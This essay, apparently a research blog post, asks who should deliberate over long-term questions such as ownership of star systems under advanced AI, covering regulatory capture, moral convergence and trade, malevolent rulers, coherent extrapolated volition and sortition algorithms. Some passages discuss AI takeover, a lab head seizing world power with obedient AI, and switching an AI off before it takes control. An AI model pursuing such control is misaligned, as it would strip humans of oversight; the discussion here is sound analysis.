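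As reported, none of these statements specifies which humans would be in control. A dictator with an obedient robot army would count as "human control", and so would an elected government or a world assembly. That vagueness may be why such different governments can all accept the phrase. A treaty on human control could still help, because people can't deliberate freely if AI has taken over. But it wouldn't require the consortium that owns the ships to share its decision with anyone.

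### Influence on lawmakers

Legislators could answer the question themselves, but they get much of their information from the industry they would regulate. For their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about *regulatory capture*, in which policy comes to serve an industry instead of the public. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak AI rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

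Fifteen of the 17 experts in the study named agenda-setting as a way that AI companies influence policy, 13 named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named information management. These are close to the powers that decide an assembly's verdict, since a company that shapes both the question and the evidence may never have to bribe anyone. The study collected these experts' opinions about US policy and didn't measure how often the companies got what they wanted.

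AI companies and their backers have also spent heavily on elections. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. Although the two groups disagree about policy, both give people who profit from AI more influence over who regulates it.

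The Korea Times observes that AI arguably contributed to sweeping Democratic gains in the November midterms, and that the winners were sceptical of data centres. This is decent evidence that elections still limit the industry, because companies can't build data centres where local people and their representatives refuse them. It is weaker evidence that the industry's campaign spending failed, since a political committee can back friendly candidates in either party.

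### Insiders and the public

If AI developers wanted roughly what everyone else wants, it would matter less that so few of them make the decisions. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

People with different forecasts can still share the same values. Two people can disagree about whether AI will cure cancer by 2030 while both hoping that it does. The staff's forecasts may also be right, in which case a representative assembly would start out less informed than the staff. Still, forecasts affect what people think is urgent. People who expect rapid progress may want to settle the ownership of space soon, while those who don't may never think to ask for a say in it.

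*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, found that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But similar shares of the two groups, 57 percent of experts and 55 percent of the public, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The experts included academics as well as company staff, and Pew didn't ask either group about anything like the division of other star systems. These surveys therefore don't show how far a body of AI developers would differ from a representative one on the deferred questions.

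The public seems reluctant to leave AI regulation to either companies or politicians. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites polling in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans considered it urgent that the government pursue AI regulation, and a survey in which they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle it. Rose, who previously worked on public consultations at Meta, wants ordinary people to set the priorities and experts to carry them out.

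### What holds them back

Competition gives users some power over how AI behaves. Wiblin told MacAskill that he had stopped using Google's Gemini because its flattery troubled him, and he could easily switch to another company's model. But competition rewards companies for pleasing each customer, and many people enjoy flattery. It also protects people only from things they can opt out of, and cancelling a subscription doesn't let a customer avoid the consequences of a company's plan for outer space.

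Courts have restrained the US government at least once. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling protected the company's freedom to refuse the government, but it also left Anthropic's unelected leaders to decide which military uses of its models are acceptable.

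State officials have also had some influence over company ownership. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its restructuring, and the nonprofit kept control. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters had at least an indirect say.

Employees may be the strongest check for now, because the companies still need them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. In 2023 a staff revolt at OpenAI brought back a chief executive whom the board had removed. Workers can strengthen a company's leader as well as restrain one, and they will have less power to do either as AI takes over their work.

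## Whether it matters who deliberates

How much the membership of a deliberating body matters depends largely on how likely *convergence* is, meaning that everyone who thought long and well enough would reach the same answers. If they would, it would hardly matter that a few companies and governments can decide who deliberates.

If almost any intelligent being, including AI systems and aliens, would reach the same conclusions on reflection, then a small group or even a dictator who reflected sincerely could decide who owns the stars. If humans would agree with one another but not with AIs, any group of humans could decide, and the urgent task would be to keep AI from taking control. But if few people would agree, a faction that chooses the deliberating body's members also determines what it decides.

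Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine these possibilities in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They say the view that only humans would converge is common, but the least plausible of the three. If the best futures are a narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something else would have to lead people there, such as arguments much stronger than the opposing ones, and it would probably lead aliens and AIs there too.

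A dictator would do as well as anyone else only if convergence were widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power would reach the correct view and want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think this is pretty unlikely. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they describe MacAskill's surprise at how many people expect roughly this, including people who doubt that moral questions have objective answers.

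### Why today's agreement may not last

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but the agreement may be shallow, because these things help with almost any goal. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both want hospitals. With enough technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people have few desires left, and the second might regard that as a disaster.

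Social pressure also produces agreement. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A faction that controlled the world would face no such pressure.

Forethought compares the moral reflection people have done so far to a walk of 10 metres. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction would leave them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill also calculate that if views wander at random, the expected distance between two of them grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The calculation assumes that good arguments don't move people's views in any particular direction, which believers in convergence deny.

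Those believers can point to the past few centuries, when much of the world rejected slavery and came to accept democracy and women's rights. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that modern people naturally approve of a trend that ends with modern values. The trend may also have causes that won't last, such as the economic success of liberal societies at a time when human labour was valuable. And much of the progress came from mistreated groups who protested and went on strike, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do either.

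AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. Each person might even run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. But people would still have to want the results. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even while suspecting that, after ages of impartial thought, they would give the money to strangers instead.

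Greater wealth might not make people much more altruistic either. The hopeful argument is that personal wants run out, so somebody with a billion times today's resources would spend nearly all of them on others. But the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 percent of the $800 billion their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. Some wants may also have no limit, such as a desire to collect galaxies.

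### With and without moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against wide convergence has two halves, one for each answer to the question of whether moral truths exist.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, people have a better chance of reaching the same moral beliefs, but the truth might strike most of them as strange, because nothing guarantees that it is close to what they already want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily motivates a person to avoid it. If it does, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to listen to moral arguments. If it doesn't, they can accept the truth and ignore it, like someone who believes they ought to give more to charity and never does.

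If there are no such truths, people can only ask what they themselves would favour after ideal reflection. Morality is then much closer to what each person wants, and nothing leads different people to the same answer. Even two people who conclude that only pleasure matters still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They also have to decide how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions and how much to let themselves change.

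The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. Some AI safety researchers fear that an AI with goals only slightly different from ours would create a worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to other people's goals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups agree about most practical questions today, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith calls the claim that humans' values would converge "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended".

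Carlsmith still thinks a great many people whose values differ from his would do far better than a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, so two well-meaning rulers could each waste nearly all of it by the other's standards. Someone less exacting, who would be content with a rich, peaceful and free world, can accept many more rulers, but should still care who deliberates because some people with power don't want others to be free.

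### Moral trade

People who never agree may still be able to bargain. In a *moral trade*, groups with different values each give up something that matters less to them in exchange for something that matters more. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

On a larger scale, environmentalists could keep the Earth wild while utilitarians filled distant galaxies with happy people. Two groups can sometimes share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create a society whose members have plenty of both. AI could find such bargains and make contracts nobody can break. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider trade the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. Trade requires only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million,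 to reach the right moral view.

In the space-settlement example, the 60 percent who want to wait a century may mainly fear an irreversible rush, while the 40 percent may mainly want to be sure of getting some stars. A deal could guarantee the 40 percent their stars if they agree to wait the century. But if the consortium controls every ship, it can take the stars without offering anything in return.

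Concentrated power can also block moral trade because a small ruling group may have no member who holds the correct view, or some other view that deserves consideration. A dictator who cares nothing for digital minds will probably not meet a bargaining partner who does. If power were spread out, even a small minority could offer something in return for decent treatment of those minds, and the rest might agree because they would give up little.

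Trade can also fail when power is widely spread. Environmentalists and utilitarians can bargain because they want different things, but two groups who both want as many galaxies as possible have much less to offer each other. The same goes for two religions that want to fill the same temples with worshippers of different gods. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists might make up about 10 in 1,000 of the people who always want more resources, so they would still be a small minority of those competing for them.

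Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the animal lover refuses, the person may carry out the threat, but giving in would give others a reason to make similar threats. People with the best values are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody hurt an animal.

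Even if everyone has a vote, a majority could also ban what a minority values most, which would prevent the minority from trading for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which arguably forbid the best purchases available to someone who cares only about pleasure.

MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential value. He now puts the figure at 5 to 10 percent, partly because of moral trade. He leaves aside the risk of futures with enormous amounts of suffering, a large omission given what he and Moorhouse write about threats.

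### How often a small group misses a view

Simple probability shows how easily a small body can leave out a rare view. If a fraction *p* of the population holds the view, and a convener picks *n* members at random, the chance that at least one member holds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A faction may choose members from among powerful people rather than at random from the whole population, and some views could be much rarer in that group. The right-hand column of this table assumes that a view held by one person in 1,000 in the population is held by only one in 10,000 in the group the faction chooses from.

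| Members | Held by 1 in 1,000 | Held by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A ruling circle of ten will almost certainly miss the view, even if the draw is fair. An assembly of 1,000 will probably include it if the draw is fair, but probably not if all the members come from the powerful. In this example, drawing from the wrong group reduces the chance of including the view as much as making the assembly ten times smaller. Real factions may do worse than the table suggests, because colleagues who hired one another are not independent draws.

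A reader, OscarD, pointed out, however, that on the rare occasions when a random group of ten includes someone with the view, that person has a tenth of the power, which is 100 times the view's share of the population. On average, then, the view has as much power in a small group as in a large one, but the result in a small group depends more on chance.

Moral trade makes it a bad gamble to let a few random people decide. Suppose that a group with 0.1 percent of the world's power could bargain its way to 30 percent of what it wants, because others don't mind much, and that with 10 percent of the power it could get 60 percent. If everyone takes part, the group gets 30 percent. If ten random people decide, one of the group will be among them about once in 100 times. The group then gets 60 percent, and otherwise it gets nothing, so its average is 0.6 percent. MacAskill confirmed that this was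 the argument he and Moorhouse had in mind. If there were no gains from trade, and the value achieved rose in proportion to power, the averages would be equal.

The same table applies to people who want something terrible. If one person in 1,000 is a certain kind of sadist, ten people chosen at random probably won't include one, but 10,000 almost certainly will. Moorhouse raises a related worry that harm, like good, could grow with the number of actors. A large body is therefore safer only if its rules let sadistic members persuade and bargain but not hurt anyone.

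### What kind of person seizes power

The small groups discussed so far have been random, but people who seize power are not a random sample. According to Forethought's essay on path-dependence, this worries MacAskill because he expects would-be world dictators to be unusually high in the *dark tetrad* of personality traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Such a ruler would be more likely than an average person to torture enemies for entertainment. The ruler would also be less likely to reflect, because much moral progress comes from having to answer critics, which a dictator never has to do.

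In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and that advanced technology could let similar people do permanent damage. These traits vary by degree. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent slip up, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who would enjoy watching torture, or would kill old friends to protect their own position.

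Even a moderate link between such traits and success could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100 is malevolent in this sense, and that malevolent people are 20 times as likely as others to seize power. About 17 percent of those who seized it would then be malevolent, which is a frightening risk with a ruler whom nobody can remove.

The evidence on rulers' personalities is suggestive but not strong. Dictators rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask other people about them. For Saddam Hussein, the psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal asked eleven Iraqis who had lived under his influence for many years, and for Kim Jong-il they relied on a single South Korean psychiatrist. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros later compared experts' ratings of 14 autocrats with ratings of other politicians, and the autocrats scored lower on agreeableness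 and higher on dark traits. But the experts knew what these rulers had done, and if they inferred a ruler's cruelty from a massacre, their rating can't independently explain the massacre.

A second doubt concerns how people would gain power in future. Past dictators had to charm, deceive and frighten many allies to gain power. Somebody who took over with the help of obedient AI might need those skills less, and might just have happened to be running the right company at the right time. Screening leaders for bad character would also be difficult. According to *What is malevolence?*, malevolent people can be hard to recognise, partly because dark traits are compatible with sincere moral convictions.

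Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, goes further and leans towards thinking that a human who seized control of the world would be worse than an AI that did. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward their AI systems only for good behaviour. An AI with strange goals might waste the future, but it would have little reason to take revenge on anyone.

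Davidson also gives reasons to doubt this conclusion. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had gone badly wrong, and developers may increasingly train AI to finish tasks rather than to be kind. A human ruler might behave better once secure, since people with dark traits often behave badly to get ahead, and the ruler of a rich world would have nobody left to overtake. Forethought published the comparison as a rough note, but it is at least a reason to question the assumption that any human ruler would be better than any AI.

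### Seeking power for oneself

Some readers might draw the unwelcome conclusion that if other people won't converge on the right values, and the people who seize power are often cruel, then perhaps a decent person should try to seize power first.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who has a billionth of all power in a world where almost nobody converges. By that person's values, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they ruled everything. A lifetime of successful scheming might multiply their power by 100, which would raise the future's value to a millionth of that maximum, a gain of about one part in a million.

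In a world where humans, AIs and aliens broadly converge, suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and would on average achieve 10 percent of its potential if it did. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is again one part in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that. Nobody knows which world this is, so they recommend acting mostly as if people would converge, because honest work achieves more in that world than scheming achieves in the other.

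This reply is good for an ordinary reader but weaker for the people most able to seize power. Suppose the head of a leading AI company could get a one-in-1,000 chance of ruling the world. In the world without convergence, that chance is worth a thousandth of the maximum, or 1,000 times what the ordinary schemer gained. To match it in the other world, the company head would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Somebody who decides how carefully a company builds its AI might manage that, but the comparison is now close. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow an exception for anyone who could enormously multiply their own power.

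The company head should also consider that rivals can make the same calculation. Each might sincerely believe that their own values are the good ones, but at most a few of them could be right. The evidence on character gives an ambitious person another reason to doubt that they are one of those few.

### Extrapolating everyone

An AI developer who did not want to rule might still have to decide whose values a very powerful AI should serve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it serve everyone's. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave people's options open where they didn't. This would not require an assembly, but somebody would still have to choose whose minds the AI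 consulted.

Yudkowsky argues for consulting all of humanity and not just the programmers, partly because the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He also argues that they may be wrong about morality without knowing it, and that an AI built on their principles could make the error permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the proposal, gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks who program an AI with their own values and condemn their descendants to glorious deaths in battle.

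Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of making a mistake. Telling them to adopt American values would be useless, just as they could not persuade him to follow the Qur'an. But each side believes that people who knew more would agree with it, so each could advise the other to consult the whole world, and Yudkowsky follows that advice himself.

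An early reader, Samantha Atkins, asked whether a rare, wise group might have a better vision than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could recognise wisdom only by looking at human judgments of what is wise. If most people would choose the group's vision once they were wiser, extrapolating from everyone should produce the same vision.

This reply depends on convergence, which Yudkowsky recognized might not happen. He considered it a real possibility that only 20 percent of people would turn out to be nice, and that the other 80 percent would let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to fix the result in advance, because that would amount to taking over the world, but he was willing to let somebody switch the AI off before it took control.

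Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If it rejects the result, it tries again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would have them ignore everyone else if they had the power. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down safely and its developers rethink what to do next. The contributors can't write the answer, but their veto may still influence it, just as a constituent assembly may write its text to please a king who can veto it. If the contributors are a small group of funders, they might reject a fair result as easily as a cruel one.

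People could also dispute giving everyone equal weight. A commenter on the article noted that a rich person might prefer weights based on present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights might not prevent a fight, because researchers, investors and regulators would lose most of their influence. That is a fair point about politics, but it gives no reason to think the rich would choose better.

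The rules for combining people's wishes matter too. In one scheme for bargaining between different values, a lottery makes one participant dictator if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg objected that a small minority could exploit this default. Suppose 1 percent of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell was 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99 percent all agreed about heaven, the lottery would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to them. They would prefer an empty universe, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for agreeing to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023.

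Despite these problems, uncertainty about whether the programmers and the rest of humanity would reach the same view is a reason to include more people. Consulting everyone does little harm if they would agree, while consulting only the programmers overrides billions of people if they wouldn't. The exception is if most people's considered values really are worse than the programmers', which any group of programmers will be tempted to believe.

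### The case for a small body

One advantage of a small body is speed. Ten people can meet tonight, while an assembly of thousands may need months to learn the subject. Speed matters in an emergency, such as a rival's launch that will become irreversible within hours, but it matters less for a question that humanity has deliberately left open. A small group can handle the emergency without also deciding who owns the stars.

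Some facts are also dangerous to spread, such as how to make a new virus. Forethought notes that very little has been written publicly about threats between powerful groups, because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. A large public body could not safely discuss everything. It could appoint a few members to study the dangerous material and report back, but the others would have to trust them.

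Expertise is the most important advantage. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued for *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. He thinks citizens have a right not to be governed by the choices of ignorant voters, much as defendants have a right not to be tried by a jury that ignores the evidence. One of his options is to give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. In another, everybody votes and takes the test, and statisticians estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed. This second option resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but it is more modest and uses present-day methods.

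Brennan is right that many voters know little, and most people today know nothing about the ownership of star systems. But a faction could write a test for voters that its opponents tended to fail. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Knowing more also doesn't show that a person has better values. A rocket engineer may know how fast a ship can reach a star system and still care only about owning it.

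In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore answers the general case for expert rule by arguing that large, inclusive groups can make better decisions because their members think in different ways. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people really hold a switchblade, and another notices marks on a witness's nose that suggest she wears glasses. Nobody could have known before the trial that these details would matter, just as nobody can say today which experiences will help with a moral question that humanity takes up in a century, so it is risky to exclude anyone in advance.

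Landemore draws on a mathematical model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). They simulated problem-solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver could check only the numbers at a few fixed distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when it found none. The next solver continued from that spot. Teams of randomly chosen solvers slightly outperformed teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places.

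A smaller example shows why this can happen. Two experts solve the same six problems out of ten, and an amateur solves only the other four. Together the two experts solve six problems, while one expert and the amateur solve all ten.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticised it as nearly empty. The theorem assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other kind of solver can do better. A large enough random team will include every kind of solver, so it always reaches the best answer. The team of top performers can consist entirely of copies of the single best solver. The conclusion is therefore unsurprising, because the theorem compares a team that has every skill with a team that has only one expert's skills.

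Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing. The simulation has a separate weakness, because skill counts for little when the numbers are random. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) changed the model so that good answers lay near other good answers, as they often do in real subjects, and found that teams of the best performers could then do better than random teams. Diversity can still help when experts share a blind spot, but nobody has proved that random crowds generally outperform specialists.

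Even a perfect version of the theorem would settle only part of the question, because it assumes that all the solvers on the ring want the highest number and recognise it when they see it. The consortium and the 60 percent who want to wait a century may agree on every fact about the ships and still want different things. A team of brilliant problem-solvers chosen by the consortium would only find a better way to get the consortium what it wants.

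## Choosing deliberators by lot

If people don't trust a convener to pick the members of a deliberating body, the convener could choose them by lot. The ancient Athenians filled most of their public offices this way, a method also called *sortition*. Modern governments use it for *citizens' assemblies*, in which ordinary people learn about a question, discuss it and recommend an answer. By 2021, more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running such assemblies, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

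*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of governing advanced AI this way, claims that random selection "shields against capture". This is partly true, because a faction can't give seats to its friends if a lottery fills them, and members who will never run for re-election don't need its money. But real assemblies don't use a simple lottery, and their departures from one give a faction several chances to capture them.

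### From invitation to final draw

The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom usually only 2 to 5 percent accept. These volunteers form a pool and report their age, sex, education and whatever else the organisers consider relevant. The organisers then set quotas, requiring for example that a panel of 40 include between 19 and 21 women. A computer program draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

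The quotas correct for the fact that some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Suppose that half of a population went to university, and that 6 percent of graduates accept an invitation but only 2 percent of non-graduates do. If the organisers send 5,000 letters to each half, 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates accept, so the pool is 75 percent graduates. A quota of 20 seats for each half corrects this. Within the pool, a non-graduate then has a 20 percent chance of a seat and a graduate less than 7 percent, but the average chance for people who received a letter was the same in both halves, 1 in 250.

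Quotas do this only for traits that the form measures. The 100 non-graduates who volunteered may, for example, be more confident in public than the 4,900 who did not, or more likely to have their weekends free.

This could easily reverse a verdict. In the space-settlement example, 60 percent of humanity wants to wait a century and 40 percent backs the consortium. Suppose the consortium sends the invitations in its own name. People who want to wait distrust it, so only 2 percent of them accept, compared with 6 percent of its supporters. Only a third of those who accept then want to wait. If opinion doesn't vary with age, sex, education or country, quotas on those traits won't correct the imbalance, and an assembly of 1,000 will back the consortium by about 667 to 333. An audit of the final draw wouldn't detect the problem, because the bias comes from who accepted the invitations.

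### What the fair-selection algorithm equalises

For a long time, organisers used programs that added members to the panel one at a time and avoided choices likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and her colleagues tested one of these programs, which they call LEGACY, and found that it gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. The worst affected were people with several traits that were common in the pool. If many graduates, older people and city-dwellers volunteered, an older graduate from a city could be practically excluded.

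The LEXIMIN algorithm finds a set of panels that meet the quotas and gives each one a probability. It chooses the probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel using those probabilities.

Suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and the volunteers are one woman and three men. The woman gets a seat under any program. LEXIMIN gives each man a one-in-three chance, while a worse program might pick the same man every time.

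The researchers compared the two algorithms on ten real pools from Europe and North America. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 percent. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03 percent under LEGACY and 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 percent of an equal chance. In the median pool, 46 percent of the volunteers had a chance under LEGACY that was below the lowest chance under LEXIMIN.

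The gain required little computing, since the slowest case took 67 minutes on a laptop. In the one pool where the researchers checked, LEXIMIN represented combinations of traits, such as young women, about as accurately as LEGACY. But LEXIMIN equalises the chances of selection only among volunteers, and only as far as the quotas allow.

A dishonest convener could also run any such program repeatedly until it produced a panel they liked. To prevent this, the researchers helped organisers in Michigan hold a public draw. They turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning number. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. The draw safeguards the last step well, but it doesn't show who received the letters.

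A newer method, described in *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), chooses among possible panels as randomly as it can. This may help a little with traits that nobody measured, though it still can't seat anyone who never joined the pool. On a large set of real lotteries, the method's panels did well on diversity across combinations of traits and often satisfied quotas the algorithm had not been given.

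Organisers also have to keep the panel representative after the draw, because some members drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) presents an algorithm that accounts for dropouts in advance. It relies on an estimate of how likely each person is to leave, and a convener can change those odds by paying members badly or meeting when poorer people have to work.

### Lying to get a seat

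LEXIMIN's designers later found that volunteers can manipulate it by lying about their traits, because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest. In the pool of one woman and three men, a man who claimed to be a woman would raise his chance from a third to a half. In real pools, a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce and claims to have them can sometimes guarantee their own selection, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*.

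An alternative called Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which leaves little to gain from lying. Unfortunately, in eight of nine real pools it gave somebody a chance of zero or close to it. Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, Goldilocks, minimises the sum of two ratios:

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

If the average chance of selection is 10 percent, the highest 20 percent and the lowest 5 percent, the score is 20/10 + 10/5 = 4. Perfect equality scores 2, and a lowest chance of zero makes the score infinite. In seven of the nine pools, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of the best possible value for both the highest and the lowest chance. In the hardest pool, its highest chance was 1.38 times the best possible value, while LEXIMIN's was 3.5 times the best possible value.

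No selection algorithm can remove volunteers' incentive to lie when the quotas are tight. In four of the nine pools, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat under every algorithm. A larger pool weakens the incentive, more so under Goldilocks than under LEXIMIN.

Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie about themselves usually claim to belong to marginalised groups, choose traits that are hard to check, and act alone. The two researchers acknowledge that this could change if sortition becomes more important in politics. An assembly that decided who owned the stars would attract organised liars, and a faction with good data on the pool could tell its supporters exactly what to claim.

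Opinion is the most awkward trait to select for, because people can lie about it. An organiser who fears that opponents of the consortium won't volunteer could reserve 600 of the 1,000 seats for people who say they want to wait. If 101 of those people are lying and the other 400 members support the consortium, the consortium wins by 501 to 499.

### What became of the French and Irish proposals

President Emmanuel Macron convened France's Citizens' Convention for Climate after a planned rise in fuel tax set off the Yellow Vest protests of 2018. He asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

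The members met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. They adopted 149 proposals and voted down a 28-hour working week. Macron accepted 146 of the proposals and rejected a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The government rarely adopted proposals unchanged, even after accepting them. In 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10 percent of the proposals unchanged, weakened 37 percent and rejected the rest. The government's own count was much more favourable because it included partly implemented proposals. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

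A convener can therefore select members fairly, let them speak freely and still get largely the policy it would have chosen anyway. Macron was an elected president who had to get laws through parliament, and some of the changes were ordinary legislative compromise, but the Convention had no power to make him keep his promise.

Ireland's record is better. Flanigan and colleagues credit two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Politicians made up a third of the first, the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, and their presence may have made other politicians more willing to act on its advice. The second had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. In 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted on the question favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, further than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then examined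 the assembly's recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

It is hard to know how much the assembly changed this result, because opinion polls had already shown majorities for some liberalisation. The assembly probably did more to persuade cautious politicians that a referendum was safe. The public vote also gave the decision more authority than 99 people could have.

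The Irish cases also show that the process can fail both when members are selected and when the government acts on their recommendations. In early 2018, the organisers discovered that a recruiter for the polling company had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had joined after the abortion vote, but they attended a meeting before anyone noticed. In 2024, after a later assembly on gender equality, the government asked voters to approve a weaker duty to support family carers than the assembly had recommended. About 74 percent voted no, some because they thought the new wording did too little.

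### Sampling the world

There is no register of everyone in the world, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly began by choosing places at random. A computer picked 100 points on the map, using NASA population data to make each region's chance of selection proportional to its population. The organisers found a local group near each point, and these groups approached people in streets, homes and public places. This produced a pool of about 675 people, from which a final lottery chose 100, with quotas for sex, age, region, education and attitude to climate change.

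The 100 members met online for about 11 weeks, helped by interpreters and by local hosts who supplied internet connections. They presented a declaration at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had committed to act on it, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

The sampling method is more relevant than the declaration to a deferred decision that would bind everyone. National governments did not choose the delegations, so no ruler could hand-pick one. A country with 17 percent of the world's people could expect about 17 members. The method was weakest at the local level, where groups decided whom to approach and could have favoured acquaintances or people likely to say yes.

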